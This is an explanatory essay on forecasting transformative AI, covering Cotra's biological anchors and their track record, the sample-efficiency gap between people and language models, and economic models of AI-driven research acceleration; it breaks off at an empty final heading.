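Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation done by every nervous system in our evolutionary history. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. A rate of 10^4 FLOP/s per animal over 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years) gives a total of 10^41 FLOP, which is 200 trillion times Grok 4's training compute.

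All three inputs are very rough. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* gives an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics, with an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP. This is fairly close to Cotra's figure, but the post is marked as a draft that may not be fully fact-checked.

Even if the count were exact, developers could not infer from it how much compute they need. Evolution selected for survival, and most of the animals counted were worms. Developers can select for intelligence directly and use gradient descent instead of random mutation, which suggests that 10^41 FLOP is far more than they need. However, the figure covers only nervous systems. Developers who wanted to repeat evolution would also have to simulate an environment, which could take more computation than the animals themselves.

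### From biology to a date

Cotra used these figures to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her framework treats compute as the key bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's summary. It assumes that researchers can estimate the brain's computation, that a machine of similar size could match the brain, that the compute needed to train it can be worked out in advance, and that effective compute will grow enough to meet that need. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), her forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

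Neuroscientists may not yet know enough about the brain to estimate how much computation it does. By 1986 biologists had mapped the connections among all 302 neurons of the nematode *C. elegans*, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. However, even a large error in the estimate would change the forecast fairly little. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and training needs 100 times more compute than expected, the result is delayed by only two years.

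Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues against the idea that a machine with about as much computing power as a brain should have similar abilities. Its first example is Moravec's 1988 prediction that computers would reach human-level intelligence around 2010. By then, supercomputers had the speed he thought necessary, but nobody knew how to program them to think. Yudkowsky points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He argues that brains and machines use their resources so differently that we learn almost nothing about their relative abilities from matching one quantity.

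Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, replies in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) that the method is meant to set rough limits on the date. He argues that if some amount of computation is very likely to be enough, the year when developers can afford it is a rough latest date, though a new method might get there sooner. Yudkowsky anticipates this defence in his essay, arguing that if new methods will predictably arrive first, the forecaster already knows that the estimate is too late and should move it earlier. This is a strong objection to reading 2052 as a central estimate, but it doesn't refute the argument for an upper bound.

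The compute needed for training is the hardest part to infer. Cotra gave most weight to estimates based on a neural network of roughly brain-like size, the number of training examples it needs, and the time each example takes. She called that time the horizon length, meaning the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has improved the model. Suppose a network runs at 10^16 FLOP/s and needs 10^14 examples. If each example takes one second, training takes 10^30 FLOP. If each takes a year, training takes 3 × 10^37 FLOP. Cotra's median estimates for 2020 were about 3 × 10^34 FLOP for medium horizons and 10^38 FLOP for long ones.

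The biological anchors, including the lifetime and evolution figures, range from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP. This wide range barely constrains the forecast, which depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets. Cotra stated her weights explicitly, giving 10% to the evolution figure and 10% to the possibility that every anchor was too low.

### How the forecast has held up

Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks Cotra was right that AI would improve steadily as effective compute grew, but now considers her central date implausibly late. Using a 2025 review by John Crox, he attributes most of the error to her estimate of how fast effective compute would grow. She expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Crox's figures, from Epoch AI, show 10.7-fold growth.

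Cotra's largest mistake was about algorithms. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but the review gives a threefold improvement a year. This difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. She had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, then assumed slower progress because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

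An error in the growth rate compounds every year. Increasing effective compute a trillionfold from GPT-3's level, which would roughly reach Cotra's medium-horizon estimate, would take 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the compute needed for training would shift these dates by only one or two years. Crox put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which then predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level ability, in 2030.

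In an earlier critique, the blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about hardware but right that the result depended on one or two weakly supported numbers. Nostalgebraist had given algorithmic progress as an example. Another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, noted that the model used single values for such inputs, which made its range of dates too narrow.

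Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI to arrive before the compute in Cotra's forecast became available. Alexander argues that no new approach has arrived, and that reasoning models were too small a change to count. But he credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than 2050, since either a new approach or faster progress with the old one would have brought the date forward.

The retrospective is better evidence about growth rates than about the biological anchors. It compares Cotra's date with newer forecasts, because no one yet knows when AGI will arrive or how much training it will take. Alexander says that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result, since the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, though he admits this may be luck. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised the model, replaced the biological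 anchors with his own estimate of the compute required, so the model's treatment of growth can be useful even to someone who rejects the anchors.

The growth rate is also uncertain. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows tenfold, as Anson Ho guesses, and the two rates can be multiplied, effective compute would reach a trillion times GPT-3's level in 2027. That would directly test the biological estimate of the compute needed for training.

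## How much people and machines learn from the same experience

People seem to be far more sample-efficient than machines, meaning they need far less experience to reach a given level of skill. Llama 3 405B, for example, trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of years. The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as experience.

### Where to start counting

To compare how efficiently people and machines learn from experience, we can count how much experience each needs to reach the same level of skill at the same task. If a person plays a new card game well after 50 hands and a program needs 5,000, the person is 100 times as sample-efficient at that game. Sample efficiency doesn't take computation into account, so two programs that need the same number of hands are equally sample-efficient, even if one computes for a second between hands and the other for a year.

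Deciding where the count should start is harder. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but by age 16 has also spent nearly 90,000 waking hours learning how objects move and how people behave. Counting from birth makes the teenager's experience over 4,000 times as large as counting only the practice.

### The million-fold figure

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that it isn't clear AI companies have made much progress on sample efficiency. He thinks they have improved their models mostly with more and better data. He estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. At 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that rate gives 210 million words, which is close to his estimate. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel calls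 close to a million-fold difference.

Only the top of his range gives a ratio that high. Llama 4 Scout has the largest disclosed training set listed in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post that argues against Patel's kind of comparison.

| Training text | Tokens | Multiple of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 7,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 15.6 trillion | 78,000 |
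| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 200,000 |
| Needed for a million-fold difference | 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

These ratios also compare learners with different skills. A frontier model can answer questions about medicine, law and chemistry in dozens of languages, which no adult can do after 200 million words. People still do better at other tasks, however much text the model was trained on. The million-fold figure therefore compares amounts of text, and the difference in sample efficiency could be much larger or much smaller.

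Patel's comparisons of single skills are closer to the definition. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. For driving, he puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude, even if a teenager's whole life counts as learning to drive. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or 3,800 times the teenager's waking life, though Tesla presumably trains on only part of that driving.

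### Would a brain-sized model need less text?

Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel argues that, according to the scaling law, even unlimited parameters would cut the text needed for a given loss only about tenfold. This is a reply to the suggestion that a model as large as a brain might be as sample-efficient as a person. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, while a frontier model has 5 trillion parameters by Patel's rough estimate.

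His figure follows from the condition for the best split between parameters and text, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that split, the loss from limited parameters is β/α times the loss from limited text. Unlimited parameters remove the first of these losses. The model can then reach the same total loss with a smaller amount of text, D′, for which

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) B/D^β, so D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The factor is 8.5 with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published and 7.1 with the refitted constants. Neither figure depends on the size of the training run.

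Unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a larger factor for models that developers deliberately kept small. Llama 3 405B was trained on more text than the refitted formula recommends for its size, and with unlimited parameters it would have needed 11 times less. For Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the factor is about 1,300. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes a similar point about self-driving cars, whose software has to run on a small onboard computer. Tesla's current hardware can hold at most about 32 billion parameters, so the company needs much more driving data than it would with a larger model.

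Patel's conclusion still holds for the largest models, though. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 3.73 for a model with unlimited parameters trained on 200 million tokens. A model with 55 million parameters could reach the same loss after training on 1.4 billion tokens, and it would write very poor text.

This argument concerns one method of training, which usually passes over the text once. Kim and colleagues did better by combining repeated passes, strong weight decay and averaged models, but even the extrapolated limit of their method was only a fivefold saving in data. Patel's inference that people are on a different scaling curve altogether is plausible, but loss is a poor measure of what people learn. Language models were already better than people at predicting the next token by 2022, so an adult would also have a high loss.

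### Ten million words and a hundred million

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests what a model can learn from a human amount of language. Entrants train on at most 100 million words in the "Strict" track, or 10 million in "Strict-Small". *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on the first round, reports that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically use 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The winning models in that round still outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

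*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent results. Extra passes over the text had raised scores in 2024, so the organisers limited entrants to the equivalent of ten passes. The table gives average scores on language tasks. GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones.

| System | 10 million words | 100 million words |
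|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, plain training | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Best new entry in 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than the GPT-2 design did with 100 million, so on these tasks a better method made more difference than a tenfold increase in text. Many entrants tried ordering the text from easy to hard, but changes to the design or the training task worked better. Similarly, in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), which had 18 teams, the two highest-ranked models read text in both directions at once instead of only from left to right.

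The models learn some things from so little text better than others. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On a test of everyday knowledge about the world, scores were mostly in the low fifties (guessing gives 50%). The models also scored below people on GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding. Wilcox (2025) concludes that a human-scale amount of text is enough for a model to learn robust rules of language, but that models don't yet learn them in a way that resembles how people do.

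BabyLM models are trained with much less computation than a child's brain does. GPT-BERT's training in the larger track took about 10^18 FLOP. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 13 years, roughly 350,000 times as much. The competition's results therefore can't show how much a model could learn from 100 million words with as much computation as a brain.

### Sight, touch and feedback

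A child also sees, touches and moves, and most of what a word means to a child may come from those experiences. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information a second. By that estimate, a child receives 2.4 × 10^15 bits over 12 years of waking life, about 15 times the information in the model's 40 trillion tokens of text.

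Much of what the eyes send is redundant, because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. Patel puts all sensory experience up to adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. He and Steve Byrnes, who commented on the LessWrong post, also point to people who lack a sense. Byrnes recalls that over 99% of sensory data is visual, yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else except where sight matters. If the volume of sensory data explained human sample efficiency, people born blind should learn far more slowly. This is strong evidence against that explanation, but it is little help in judging the value of acting, since blind people also explore, ask questions and have their mistakes corrected.

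Adding images or feedback has not helped BabyLM models much. In the interaction track, a larger model could correct or score what a smaller one wrote. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry in this track beat the models in the Strict track, and that no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines. The competition has since merged these tracks into the main ones. The image track supplied ready-made summaries of still pictures, which may have held those models back. It did not let them act on objects and observe the results, as a toddler does when dropping a cup.

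### What a genome can pass on

Another objection is that evolution has already done part of a person's training. The size of the genome limits the form this inheritance can take. At 2 bits per letter, the genome holds 750 megabytes, not the 3 gigabytes Patel gives, so it has only one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 10^14 synapses.

A list of which neuron each synapse connects to would fill about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times the size of the genome, because it takes about 37 bits to identify one neuron out of 100 billion. Even storing the strength of each synapse as a single bit would take 12.5 terabytes. A person therefore can't inherit anything like a trained model's parameters.

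A small inheritance can still greatly reduce how much experience a learner needs, because a few rules can apply to billions of connections. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the measures of error that learning tries to reduce. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions mattered more. Curiosity may be one example. A reward for reaching unfamiliar situations takes very little information to specify, and it helped the program Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a widely used set, including some where earlier programs had failed because rewards were so rare.

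*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment on language models that also supports compact inheritance. Before normal training, the researchers trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple random rules. The patterns contained no language, but the model then learned from ordinary text about 1.5 times as fast. This worked better than starting with ten times as much web text. The experiment shows that compact rules can help, but a 1.5-fold gain is far short of a thousandfold, so it doesn't show that they explain the human advantage.

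Patel also replies that if the trillions of tokens in pre-training only make up for what evolution gives people, a pre-trained model should pick up additional skills as quickly as an educated adult does. But developers still pay hundreds of experts to demonstrate a single skill, and a model in reinforcement learning makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student might practise once or twice.

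### Which process corresponds to a lifetime?

Charlie O'Neill replied to Patel in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, adding that the figure measures "the wrong loop". On this kind of argument, pre-training corresponds to evolution, because both are slow, wasteful processes that produce fast learners. A person's lifetime of learning then corresponds to what the finished model learns from its prompt. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its documentation once, which is about as well as a person does.

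Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects evolution as an analogy for AI training. The four processes differ in what they change and in what survives them:

| Process | What it changes | Capacity | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Genomes | 750 megabytes | Offspring inherit it |
| A person's lifetime | Synapses | 10^14 or more connections | Mostly disappears at death |
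| Pre-training | Parameters | 810 gigabytes for Llama 3 405B | Every copy of the model starts with it |
| Learning within a prompt | Temporary activity inside the model | 131,072 tokens of text for Llama 3 405B | Disappears after the session unless someone saves it |

Pre-training resembles evolution in that it happens before the model starts work and gives every copy the same start. But it also sets individual connections from examples, which evolution can't do but learning over a lifetime can. Learning within a prompt is as fast as human learning, but a prompt of 131,072 tokens can't hold the experience a person needs to become a surgeon. Since neither comparison is exact, it makes more sense to report separately how much experience it takes to create a machine learner and how much the finished learner needs to learn something new.

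Charpentier and colleagues could not get BabyLM models to learn robustly within a prompt. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism that this kind of learning depends on appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, more than ten times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

### Learning unfamiliar games

Researchers can measure the second figure using games whose rules the players don't know. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models with 32 people who had learned simple grid games in a brain scanner. At first, neither the people nor the models knew what the coloured objects did. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so the models could learn only from the record of play in their prompts.

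The models typically needed about as many steps as people to win the levels they solved. Two programs that learned each game from scratch by reinforcement learning needed orders of magnitude more. But people solved 75% of levels, while the best model solved 65% and the worst 11%. The models also made less use of what they had learned. People needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models needed 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after their reasoning had mentioned a shorter one.

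The models and people played under different conditions. The models received the positions as text, along with general hints about how such games work, and had no time limit, whereas people had 60 seconds per level. The comparison of steps also covers only levels the player won, which makes a model that fails the hard ones look better than it is.

ARC-AGI-3 builds sample efficiency into its score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains that only actions that affect the game are counted, not reasoning. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% of the credit for a level. The designers checked that random play could not win the levels after the introductory one even in a million steps, although people finish most games within minutes. In March 2026, frontier models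 scored below 1%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's preferred harness, which means that it solved nearly everything in about as few actions as the human baseline.

This is the best evidence that a finished model can learn something new as efficiently as a person, but the model may have practised on similar games. The benchmark's designers suspect this happened with their earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour codes for them without being told the codes or the name of the test.

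People depend on earlier learning too. In a 2018 experiment that the LessWrong post describes, researchers disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could not recognise things like ladders and monsters. The time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20.

### Buying experience with computation

Some programs learn quickly even when they start from random parameters. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of how a game works and practises inside that model. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It failed badly on others that need long exploration, scoring 100 on Private Eye, where people score about 70,000. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft entirely from recordings, using a hundredth as much data as earlier programs.

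These programs use a lot of computation to replace real experience with imagined experience. Byrnes objects that the comparison with people should count the imagined games too, because a person has to stop paying attention to the world to replay a game mentally, and can't do it millions of times. But if the aim is to save scarce data, only the real games matter.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that most ways of closing the gap will need more computation than frontier systems use now. Byrnes thinks that a better algorithm could save both data and computation, and that one consumer gaming GPU might be enough to train a human-level system. The post argues that this estimate is too low by a factor of at least 1,000. No existing system supports Byrnes's figure, but there may be a better method than those known so far.

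### What machines get in exchange

Machines can make up for poor sample efficiency by learning quickly. Meta's chips processed about 2.3 million tokens a second when they trained Llama 3 405B, so they got through a person's 200 million in a minute and a half. Developers can then copy the trained model exactly by loading its parameters onto more chips, whereas every new surgeon has to train for years.

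Suppose it costs $20,000 to train a person for a job and $20 million to train a model. The model costs a thousand times as much to train, so its training is cheaper per worker only if more than 1,000 copies are at work. Patel makes the same argument about spreading the cost over billions of sessions. If only ten copies are needed, because the job involves one company's peculiar software, training costs $2 million per copy.

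Copies of an AI system can also pool their experience. If 10,000 copies each work for an hour, they collect 10,000 hours of experience, about five years of full-time work. A system a thousand times less sample-efficient than a person could learn as much from that combined experience as a person learns in ten hours. To pool the experience, the developer has to collect the records, work out which attempts succeeded and train the system on them. Ten thousand copies doing nearly the same task also provide much less than 10,000 hours of varied experience.

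Poor sample efficiency is therefore a minor handicap for common tasks with plentiful examples and quick feedback, such as routine programming. It remains a major one when examples are rare, when each attempt takes months, or when the work changes faster than a developer can retrain the model. More chips don't produce more examples of a disease that has affected 50 people. Patel thinks that even software engineers often face problems far from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. According to the LessWrong post, people are likely to keep an advantage in work that changes faster than models can be retrained, unless models become good enough at learning from the few examples that fit in a prompt.

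## Human and AI research effort as an input

Finding better algorithms and building better datasets takes research effort. People did nearly all of this work until recently, but AI systems now do a growing share. If a better system speeds up the research that leads to its successor, progress could accelerate even without more chips or researchers.

### Effort divided by recalcitrance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes this process with an equation that Thorstad (2022) examines in *Against the singularity hypothesis*:

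rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

"Optimisation power" here means design effort weighted by its quality, rather than the measure in bits. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence.

Bostrom says the effort to improve an AI system can come from the project developing it, the outside world and the system itself. At first, people contribute nearly all of it. "Crossover" is his term for the point after which the system contributes most of the effort.

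Suppose the system does all the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, then

dI/dt = cI, so I = I₀e^(ct).

This is exponential growth, with a doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, then

dI/dt = cI², so I = I₀/(1 − cI₀t).

This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(cI₀). No real system can reach infinity, so the formula must fail at some point, but growth could be extremely fast before then.

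In Bostrom's example, people continue to improve the system with the same constant effort that had been doubling its capacity every 18 months. The system now adds effort that initially equals theirs and grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to the system's intelligence, that intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The table compares this with two other assumptions, using the same starting speed.

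| Months | Recalcitrance proportional to I | Constant recalcitrance | Recalcitrance falling as 1/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 17 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 25 |
| 18 | 2.1 | 3 | infinite |
| 54 | 4.0 | 15 | – |

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that Bostrom neglected the case in which recalcitrance rises with intelligence. In that case, intelligence eventually grows by roughly the same absolute amount each month, without an intelligence explosion.

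### The premises of the argument

The argument for a self-accelerating rise needs four premises:

1. The speed of improvement equals effort divided by recalcitrance.
2. A sufficiently capable AI system will work on improving itself or its successors.
3. The more intelligent the system is, the more effort it contributes.
4. Recalcitrance doesn't rise fast enough to cancel out the extra effort.

The equation in premise 1 is close to a definition, although Benthall complains that Bostrom gives no units for any of its terms. In support of premise 2, Bostrom argued that becoming more intelligent would help a system achieve almost any goal. That argument matters less now that developers themselves assign AI systems to AI research. A more intelligent system would also plausibly do more or better research.

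Most of the disagreement is about recalcitrance. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". This conclusion doesn't follow if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers defends Good's argument by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability determined whether the result was a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful.

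### What limits prediction

Benthall looks for recalcitrance in prediction, an ability that almost any intelligent system needs. He models a predictor as using Bayes' rule, P(H|D) = P(D|H)P(H)/P(D), to calculate how probable a hypothesis H is after seeing data D. The system could calculate more accurately until it applies the rule exactly, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It could start with better prior probabilities, P(H), but without data it has no basis for choosing them. It could also collect more informative data, but only by interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that a system can't get far by rewriting itself, and that concern about AI should focus on access to data.

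These limits exist, but Benthall doesn't establish how close AI systems are to them. People learn many skills from far less experience than machines need, which suggests that much better learning algorithms are possible. His treatment of prior probabilities is also too strict. An untrained Transformer and an untrained LSTM tend to learn different patterns, so choosing between them means choosing a prior, and researchers made that choice by experiment. They could run many such experiments on the same text. Benthall's argument is stronger for hardware and new data, which better reasoning alone can't supply.

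### Diminishing returns

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He objects to the growth rates, which he considers extraordinary enough to need extraordinary evidence. A 1960 model fitted hyperbolic growth to the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves. Thorstad also expects limited energy, capital and materials to hold growth back, and a single step that nobody can speed up could delay the whole process.

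Thorstad thinks Bostrom misread the history of computing. Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance assumed that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But by 2014, keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research effort as it had in 1971.

The hardware figures nevertheless support Bostrom more than Thorstad allows. With a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about 3-million-fold over that period. So although the effort per doubling rose, the effort per additional transistor, which is recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation, fell more than 100,000-fold.

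Thorstad's better objection is that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of transistors. Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding. In the published version of the paper, Thorstad (2024) adds that scaling laws fall well short of the growth Bostrom's argument needs. However, the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. In the Elo system used for chess, each additional 400 points of advantage multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, this part of the dispute has no clear answer.

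### A version with measurable quantities

Economists avoid the problem by measuring software efficiency instead of intelligence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, starts from a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be software efficiency, measured by the compute it saves, and R the research effort. In a common form of the model,

dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β).

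If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of discovery, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. A positive β means that each further percentage gain takes more effort. The growth rate of software efficiency, A, is R^λ/A^β. To keep that rate constant, research effort, R, has to double for every λ/β doublings of A. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r.

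Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling software efficiency also doubles the research those chips can do, R is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being larger than 1. With λ equal to 1 and a first doubling that takes a year, the next doublings take:

| r | Months for successive doublings |
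|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

Ideas become harder to find in every row of the table, but these diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration, because AI could add research effort faster than the difficulty grows.

When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth a year for each, which makes r about 1. If software efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, r would be 2.1. By the same method, r for Moore's law was about 5, though faster chip research would still have to wait for factories.

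### Can labour replace compute?

Research also uses compute for experiments, and AI researchers can't increase the number of chips by thinking. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) estimates that research compute at a leading laboratory was growing 3.7-fold a year and labour 2.3-fold, with compute accounting for two-thirds of the research input. Software efficiency was growing threefold a year, which gives a return to research input, r, of just under 1. On these figures, if compute stopped growing, only labour, the remaining third of the input, could increase, and the effective return would fall to about 0.3.

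This calculation assumes that labour can partly replace compute. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute sets a ceiling on research output however much labour there is. With equal weights on the two inputs and compute held at 1, total research output is:

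| Labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method examines how laboratories respond when compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries. The two inputs are substitutes if laboratories then spend a larger share of their budget on compute, and complements if they spend a smaller share.

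Labour and compute are substitutes in their basic model but complements in their second, which accounts for the growing size of the leading AI models. The second model makes sense if experiments are informative only near the scale of the best current AI models. In that case, a laboratory with ten times the compute can run no more useful experiments than before if those AI models have also become ten times larger. Small experiments can test some ideas but not others, so the true relationship between labour and compute may lie between the two results.

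The data are also sparse. In a forum discussion, Whitfill cited reports that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute that year at about $5 billion, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as research compute.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy, so the inputs to AI research are probably complementary to some degree too. Epoch AI also said it knew of no good estimate of how strong this complementarity is.

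Critics of the strong version of this argument object that the formula gives absurd results over large changes. For a laboratory with today's staff whose only computer is a person with an abacus, a σ of 0.5, as in the last column, would imply that no number of GPUs could more than double progress. A σ that fits small changes may therefore be wrong when AI multiplies the labour a thousandfold. But this doesn't prove that acceleration would last. Whitfill accepts that σ may change over time, and suggests that progress could accelerate for a while, with the acceleration fading when σ falls below 1.

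Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes software that makes AI labour cheaper from software that widens the range of tasks AI can do. If the tasks are complements, those that only people can do eventually hold up the research, however cheap AI labour becomes, and only widening the range of tasks AI can do removes the delay.

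Laboratories could learn much more by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### If training runs stop growing

Fixed compute would also limit the size of training runs. This would limit the gain from algorithms that work best at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer does. Forethought thinks algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r. An estimated r of 1 would then fall to 0.5, and the acceleration would die out.

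Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because their laboratories kept building larger ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests in an appendix that AI researchers with fixed compute might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Past rates of progress would then be a poor guide to future rates. Forethought also points out that if an acceleration began after compute had grown much further, researchers might find many algorithms that are useless at today's scale.

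### Would data stop the acceleration?

In September 2026, Tom Davidson argued in an essay for Forethought that data shortages would slow an acceleration in software progress but not stop it. He uses "software progress" to mean getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so it does not need a growing supply of data. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments.

He does expect new techniques to create a problem he calls the "paradigm tax". AI systems understand the Transformer well because their training data includes millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such material would exist. Somebody would have to generate it, because models need many varied examples and later systems would probably learn little from a few papers. Davidson expects the human-quality ceiling on training data to be another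 obstacle.

He argues that each obstacle would slow every step of progress by about the same proportion. In the example with r equal to 2, doublings that took 12, 8.5 and 6 months might instead take 18, 12.7 and 9, so each would still be shorter than the last. He would be surprised if these problems made the whole acceleration take more than twice as long.

The argument depends on the handicap staying constant, and Davidson gives little evidence that it would. In that example, the growth rate rises by 41% with every doubling of software efficiency. If the handicap from constructing better data also grew by 41% with each doubling, growth would stop accelerating. Estimates of r may also be too high, because they include past gains from filtering web pages and hiring experts, which laboratories can't repeat indefinitely. Davidson acknowledges that forecasts based on those gains, including his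 own, could be too aggressive.

He is more confident about what happens afterwards. AI researchers could develop a learning algorithm that needs as little experience as a person does, and he expects it to work outside the data centre because learning algorithms usually transfer well. The Transformer, for example, was designed for text but also works for images and sound. A thousand people doing a job could then record 300 years of experience in four months. This is plausible for common office jobs, but it assumes that the research produces such an algorithm.

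### AI's share of AI research in 2026

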